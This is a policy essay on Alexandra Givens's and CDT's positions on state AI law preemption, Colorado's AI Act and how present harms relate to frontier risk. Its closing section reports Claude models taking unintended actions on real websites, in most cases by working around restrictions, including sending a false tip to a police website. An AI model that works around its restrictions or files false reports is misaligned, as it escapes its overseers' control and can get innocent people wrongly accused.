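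Givens told Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action" while doing nothing about "the real and documented harms these systems create." The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Speaks Out Against Government Misuse of Personal Data* (2025) reprinted her comments. The same newsletter opposed the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies seek temporary exemptions from federal rules on AI.

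In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). The framework advised against creating a new regulator. MacCleery objected that it would replace state laws with very little.

A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, offered a narrower version that June. It would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years and leave deployment to the states, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). At first sight, this protects most of what Givens cares about, since employers, landlords and benefits offices all deploy AI.

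Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the division does not work, because the developer controls the training data and is the one who can fix a biased model. Givens made a similar point about divided responsibility in 2023. Under the draft, a state could presumably still punish an employer for using a biased résumé screener, but it might be unable to make the vendor test or repair the screener. How much protection would be lost depends on whether courts treated the screener as an AI model or as a product built on one.

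The Senate Commerce Committee considered several technology bills in August 2026. The Leadership Conference's coalition response, *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, called the session a "missed opportunity" because the bills would protect the privacy of people under 18 but do nothing about discrimination by AI. CDT did not sign it. That September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals in Congress. After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thought the election result could lead to a federal standard.

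### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado lost most of its 2024 AI law without any act of Congress. In January 2026, Givens still cited the law as one of the better approaches because it required transparency and testing when companies used AI in high-risk settings such as employment. By March, according to MacCleery, a rewrite had removed its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments. These are close to the general duties Givens wants Congress to adopt.

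On April 9 Elon Musk's company X.AI sued to block the act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes this as the federal task force's first win. But it is weak evidence for the task force's legal arguments, because Colorado had already agreed to pause enforcement. Legal experts had expected the executive order to do badly in court, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported, and they may still be right if a state defends its law.

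State lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower one. In June, Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it. On August 11, the attorney general proposed rules to "clarify and implement" the Colorado AI Act, according to the law firm Proskauer. These rules are most likely meant for the replacement act. If so, Colorado still regulates AI, but its law lacks much of what Givens praised.

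### The case for a single national rule

Some of the pressure on Colorado's act came from Governor Polis, the Democrat who had signed it. He said it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI," and endorsed the idea of a moratorium on state laws. Thierer, a supporter of preemption, quoted him in congressional testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Lawmakers had already delayed the act because of its costs and confusing provisions. The think tank AEI mocked the vagueness of one test in the state rules, whether a system is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Employers in New York City have had similar trouble deciding which of their tools the city's law covers.

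A small vendor might sell a résumé screener in three states. The first requires a yearly audit by race and sex, the second wants an impact assessment that also covers age and disability, and the third restricts the collection of racial data. The vendor has to pay for two sets of tests, and in the third state the law may bar it from gathering the data the first state's auditor needs. A large competitor can afford the lawyers, but the small vendor may stop selling in some states, which is a loss if its product screened applicants better than the hiring managers it would have assisted.

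Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, adds that if Congress does nothing, California in effect sets the rules for 300 million Americans, most of whom can't vote there. Frazier also worries that states where AI use is already high will pass laws that make it harder for the rest of the country to catch up, as poorer regions once lagged behind in getting electricity.

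Supporters of preemption also point to China. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation warned that China is pursuing a coordinated national strategy while American companies face a patchwork of state laws. Americans for Prosperity's letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), treats this fragmentation as a threat to national security.

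The argument from China is much stronger against laws on building frontier models than against laws on consequential decisions. Making a warehouse in Ohio check its hiring software doesn't slow the training of a new model, except perhaps by making AI a little less profitable. The argument from compliance costs does apply to hiring tools, and Givens's side doesn't have a complete answer to it. In a letter published by Check My Ads, a coalition asked for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. A floor would protect applicants in states without a law, but vendors would still face different rules wherever a state added its own.

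In June 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) made a better argument against the moratorium itself. It argued that blocking state laws would leave people exposed because Congress had not passed comprehensive AI protections. The case for letting every state add more would be weaker if Congress adopted duties as strong as those in Colorado's original act, but the 2025 moratorium included no such duties.

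### Whether safeguards help or hinder adoption

Givens told senators in October 2023 that requiring AI systems to be safe, fair, private and transparent "will not curb innovation." She argued that businesses and individuals need confidence in a product before they adopt it. Because they can't judge companies' claims for themselves, she said, legal standards would help earn their trust. On competition with China, she said the US could best distinguish itself by using AI in a way that respects people's rights.

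The claim that regulation "will not curb innovation" is too strong. A rule that hiring tools must measure essential job functions would rightly force some products off the market. Givens had acknowledged the trade-off between regulation and innovation four months earlier, warning that heavy restrictions on generated images would harm "free expression, creativity and innovation." A more defensible claim is that good rules remove products that don't work and make buyers more willing to pay for the rest.

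The evidence for that claim is weak. The Leadership Conference reports a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. Support was 81% among people who believed AI would help them. This suggests that people who like AI also want rules for it, but it doesn't show that they would use it more if the rules existed. Also, almost anyone will agree that a company shouldn't discriminate if the poll question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

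Givens's own testimony includes some evidence against her. In a 2024 survey she cited, a majority of business leaders expected to use AI in hiring by the following year, and about 70% were willing to let it reject candidates without human review. These employers weren't waiting for Congress to set standards. Monitoring software has spread through schools in the same way, although CDT's polling found that only 63% of parents and 57% of students were comfortable with it. Schools could adopt it anyway because the students it monitors aren't the ones buying it.

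This is a general problem for the argument from trust. A job applicant who distrusts a screening tool can't avoid it without giving up on the job, whereas someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it. For consequential decisions, adoption depends on the buyer's trust, and buyers already seem fairly trusting. Rules might even discourage them from adopting the tools, as apparently happened with some employers in New York City.

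The best test would compare how AI use changed after a state imposed these duties with how it changed in similar states that didn't. Colorado's original act could have provided one, but the court blocked enforcement before the act took effect.

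## How Givens relates present harms to frontier risk

The rules Givens wants mostly concern software that already helps make decisions about people. Much of the wider debate about AI is instead about frontier risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Givens's emphasis on hiring and benefits can sound like a dismissal of that risk, because it is easy to confuse three claims:

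- Denial: frontier risk isn't real.
- Distraction: concern about frontier risk takes attention away from harms that AI already causes.
- Readiness: governments should act on present harms first, because they already have the means.

The readiness claim is like the reasoning of a town council that believes its dam is dangerous but fixes the broken traffic lights first, because it has the parts for the lights and needs two years to design a new dam. A councillor who complains that talk of the dam has kept the lights off the agenda is making the distraction claim, and neither claim implies that the dam is safe.

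### What Givens said in 2023

In her June 2023 testimony on face recognition and generated images, Givens noted that many people were discussing existential risks, and said there were "concrete issues on which Congress and the U.S. government can act today." This is a weak form of the readiness claim. She didn't say how likely the existential risks are, or that Congress should leave them until later.

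A month later, Givens and other advocates met Vice President Kamala Harris. In remarks that CDT published as *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights* (2023), she warned that the focus on generative AI, or on what very powerful models might eventually do, could draw attention away from "the ways in which AI is already affecting the American people." She asked the administration to keep working on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too." Her requests included standards for the AI that federal agencies buy and rules on how recipients of federal grants must show that they don't discriminate.

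Givens came closest to denying frontier risk in an October 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, when she said, "The harms I worry about are evolutionary, not revolutionary." AI was different, she said, because it made the threats spread faster. She was talking mainly about discrimination, to an audience of charities and foundations, and "the harms I worry about" most naturally describes the focus of her own work. If the remark were a forecast about all AI harms, it would be hard to reconcile with the possibility of an AI-assisted pandemic.

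Eight days after that interview appeared, Givens told senators that congressional committees should write laws for high-risk uses of AI. Her first example was legislation on "the biosecurity and national security risks of emergent frontier models." None of these four statements denies frontier risk, and her call for legislation suggests she thought it was real. But she gave the proposal only part of one sentence and didn't say what the law should require, whereas she had listed six conditions for police face recognition.

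In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Givens to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were also members. The department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including this board, in January 2025. Givens's membership is weak evidence of her beliefs, but it is consistent with the 2023 statements.

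### Whether rules for today prepare for later risks

If frontier risk is real, addressing other problems first could mean addressing it too late. CDT and 11 other signatories responded to this concern in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The summit was mostly about frontier models. Of the four categories of risk on the agenda, only the last, AI's spread through society, covered bias and lost jobs. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that British officials chose the narrow scope partly because other international bodies already dealt with the rest. It says perhaps the greatest point of contention was how this scope affected action against bias and discrimination. Harris gave the critics' view in a speech that day. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

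CDT was one of the few civil-society groups invited to the summit. The *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which it signed, argues that there is already a decade of evidence on AI harms and much of the expertise needed to address them. It calls action on those harms "the critical groundwork needed to address potential risks" in the future. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing law, and then to add independent testing, legal liability and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the argument appealed to some people mainly concerned with catastrophe.

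The legal structure for testing carries over well from present harms to frontier risk. A law that gives independent testers access to a system, and lets a regulator punish a company that refuses, would be useful for both a résumé screener and a frontier model. The tests themselves are different. A bias audit compares average outcomes between groups, while a test for dangerous capabilities looks for the worst thing a determined user can get a model to do. A model that refused 9,999 of 10,000 requests for help making a pathogen would have an excellent average, but the one request it answered might be enough to cause a disaster.

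Disclosure can also be used to address frontier risk, with some limits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier rules commonly require developers to publish their safety protocols, often with parts redacted. Unlike publishing a hiring tool's selection rates, which helps applicants, publishing exactly how a tester got a model to design a weapon would also help attackers.

Liability is a weaker deterrent against frontier risk. California's frontier law, SB 53, puts its main duties on large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer with revenue of $600 million that caused $20 billion of damage would probably go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, so the threat of being sued for the rest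 gives the company no further reason to be careful.

Model security has almost no counterpart in civil-rights law. Nearly all the frontier rules in the CSIS comparison require developers to protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. The theft of a résumé screener would mainly harm its vendor, but someone who stole a frontier model could remove its safeguards. A government could enforce employment law very well and still have nobody who knows how to check whether a developer has secured its weights.

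The communiqué's argument is too strong if it means that governments can't prepare for frontier risk until they have dealt with today's harms. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, before Congress had passed any general law on consequential decisions. The weaker claim that governments need practice at making technology companies comply is more convincing. New York City's officials, for example, missed most of the potential breaches of the hiring-audit law that state auditors found, and an agency with that record isn't ready to inspect a frontier developer.

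### Whether frontier risk crowds out other harms

The distraction claim is causal, and most of the available evidence counts against it, though not conclusively. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI followed months of public alarm about human extinction, but it still covered housing, work and education as well as frontier models. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But interest in all areas of AI was growing, so work on present harms may have gained money while receiving a smaller share than it otherwise would have. The British summit is evidence for the claim, since frontier risk took up most of its agenda.

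More recent White House policy is weak evidence for distraction. Its turn to the security of frontier models in 2026 can't explain the low priority it gave disparate-impact enforcement, because President Trump had downgraded that enforcement in April 2025, more than a year before the June 2026 order on frontier models. State lawmakers also kept working on consequential decisions. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that their efforts were focused on chatbots and automated decision-making. A remark by House Speaker Mike Johnson gives the distraction argument some support. He said that the recommendations of the House's own AI task force, which had covered civil rights, were "rendered obsolete," partly by advances in the technology.

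Some critics go further than Givens and question the motives of people who talk about catastrophe. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, advises readers to treat technology executives' apocalyptic talk as "a misdirection play." That reading fits poorly with the positions executives took on regulation in September 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, Amodei called for independent evaluators and common safety standards, and Altman broadly agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who were playing down the need for a slowdown, rejected new regulation. The worry also isn't limited to chief executives. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the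 means to slow development if necessary.

It is more reasonable to suspect that the companies want to write the rules. The Canadian AI company Cohere warned that a safety regime built around a few dominant firms could become "a cartel by any other name." That possibility is a reason to keep the companies from controlling the regulator, whether or not the risk is real.

Catastrophic risk arguably also deserves its own priority, even if attention to it takes something from other issues. An employer can compensate a wrongly rejected applicant, but nobody can undo a pandemic, and preparations that start after a disaster are too late for its victims. Much of the work needn't compete, since an EEOC investigator who compares selection rates wouldn't otherwise be testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. The competition is mainly for time in Congress, where the readiness claim is a good reason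 to pass a hiring bill that is already drafted, but not to delay a frontier bill that is also ready.

### The objection to the word "safety"

In her speech on the summit's first day, Harris responded to the dispute by broadening "AI safety" to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to this compromise in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. Chen argued that a safety agenda leaves activists with auditing, evaluation and risk mitigation, but no way to challenge constant surveillance or the decline of workers' power.

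Chen draws a comparison with the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this framing steered reform toward modernizing the police and away from limiting what they could lawfully do.

The objection applies to much of Givens's own program, since audits and impact assessments are the routine that Chen describes, but not to some of her other proposals. A ban on untargeted face scans would stop the practice no matter how well the software performs, and limits on the data employers collect would directly reduce surveillance. The communiqué also includes the question of whether AI is the right tool for a task.

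Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. Their argument supports Givens's place in the discussion, but not a rule that present harms always come first. An inexpensive fix for a biased hiring screener might deserve priority over a vague project on loss of control, while a good test for AI assistance with pathogens might deserve priority over another survey of hiring tools.

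### Frontier rules in 2025 and 2026

In *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) says it joined more than 140 groups in a letter to Senate leaders about the threat that a proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws posed to civil rights and civil liberties. CDT's campaign against the moratorium also mattered for frontier risk, because a broad moratorium could have blocked SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The governor signed SB 53 about three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium.

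According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. But it sets no standard for the frameworks. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This comes close to the self-certification against vague standards that Givens warned senators about in 2023.

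Federal measures are weaker still. The June 2026 order created a voluntary scheme to vet top models for national-security risks and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The AI Now Institute objected that only the participating companies would see the review framework. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal AI safety center, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office.

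On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on frontier models. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

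The accord adopts external audits, which Givens has long wanted for hiring tools, but gives them no legal force. CDT signed a communiqué calling for enforceable mandates instead of voluntary measures and stating that companies must not "mark their own homework." An external audit is an improvement on self-assessment, but the company still hires the auditor and faces no announced penalty for a bad result. The published commitments also focus on models' capabilities, alignment and unauthorized access to computer systems. A company could apparently meet them without checking whether its chatbot marks down disabled applicants' résumés.

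### A hard case: Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

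Givens's 2023 statements don't discuss agents like these, so applying her position to them is an independent test and not an account of her views on the incident.

The distinction between present harm and frontier risk doesn't help much here. The incident has already happened and did little damage, but it also involved an AI system working around its maker's restrictions, which people worried about loss of control expect to see more of. The readiness claim would favor acting now if the means exist, but they exist only in part. Civil-rights law barely applies, because there is no sign that the model treated any protected group worse. The damage was also far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. But if a false tip named a real person and a detective believed it, that person could be wrongfully arrested, which is clearly the kind of harm Givens works on.

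Her demand for disclosure fits the case well. Like a job applicant unaware that software has scored them, the police couldn't respond to a problem they didn't know about. A duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped.

Testing is a harder case, because some of the unintended actions happened during tests. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, make this point about that summer's other incidents, which happened before the models were released, and want policymakers to oversee how companies run their experiments. Rules that apply only once an employer or agency starts using a product would come too late to prevent such incidents.

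Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That protects other people's websites, but a model may behave differently on imitation sites, and Givens wants tests to reflect the setting where people use a system. Regulators would have to decide how much risk a realistic test may pose to outsiders. That question hardly arises when an auditor tests a hiring tool on résumés.
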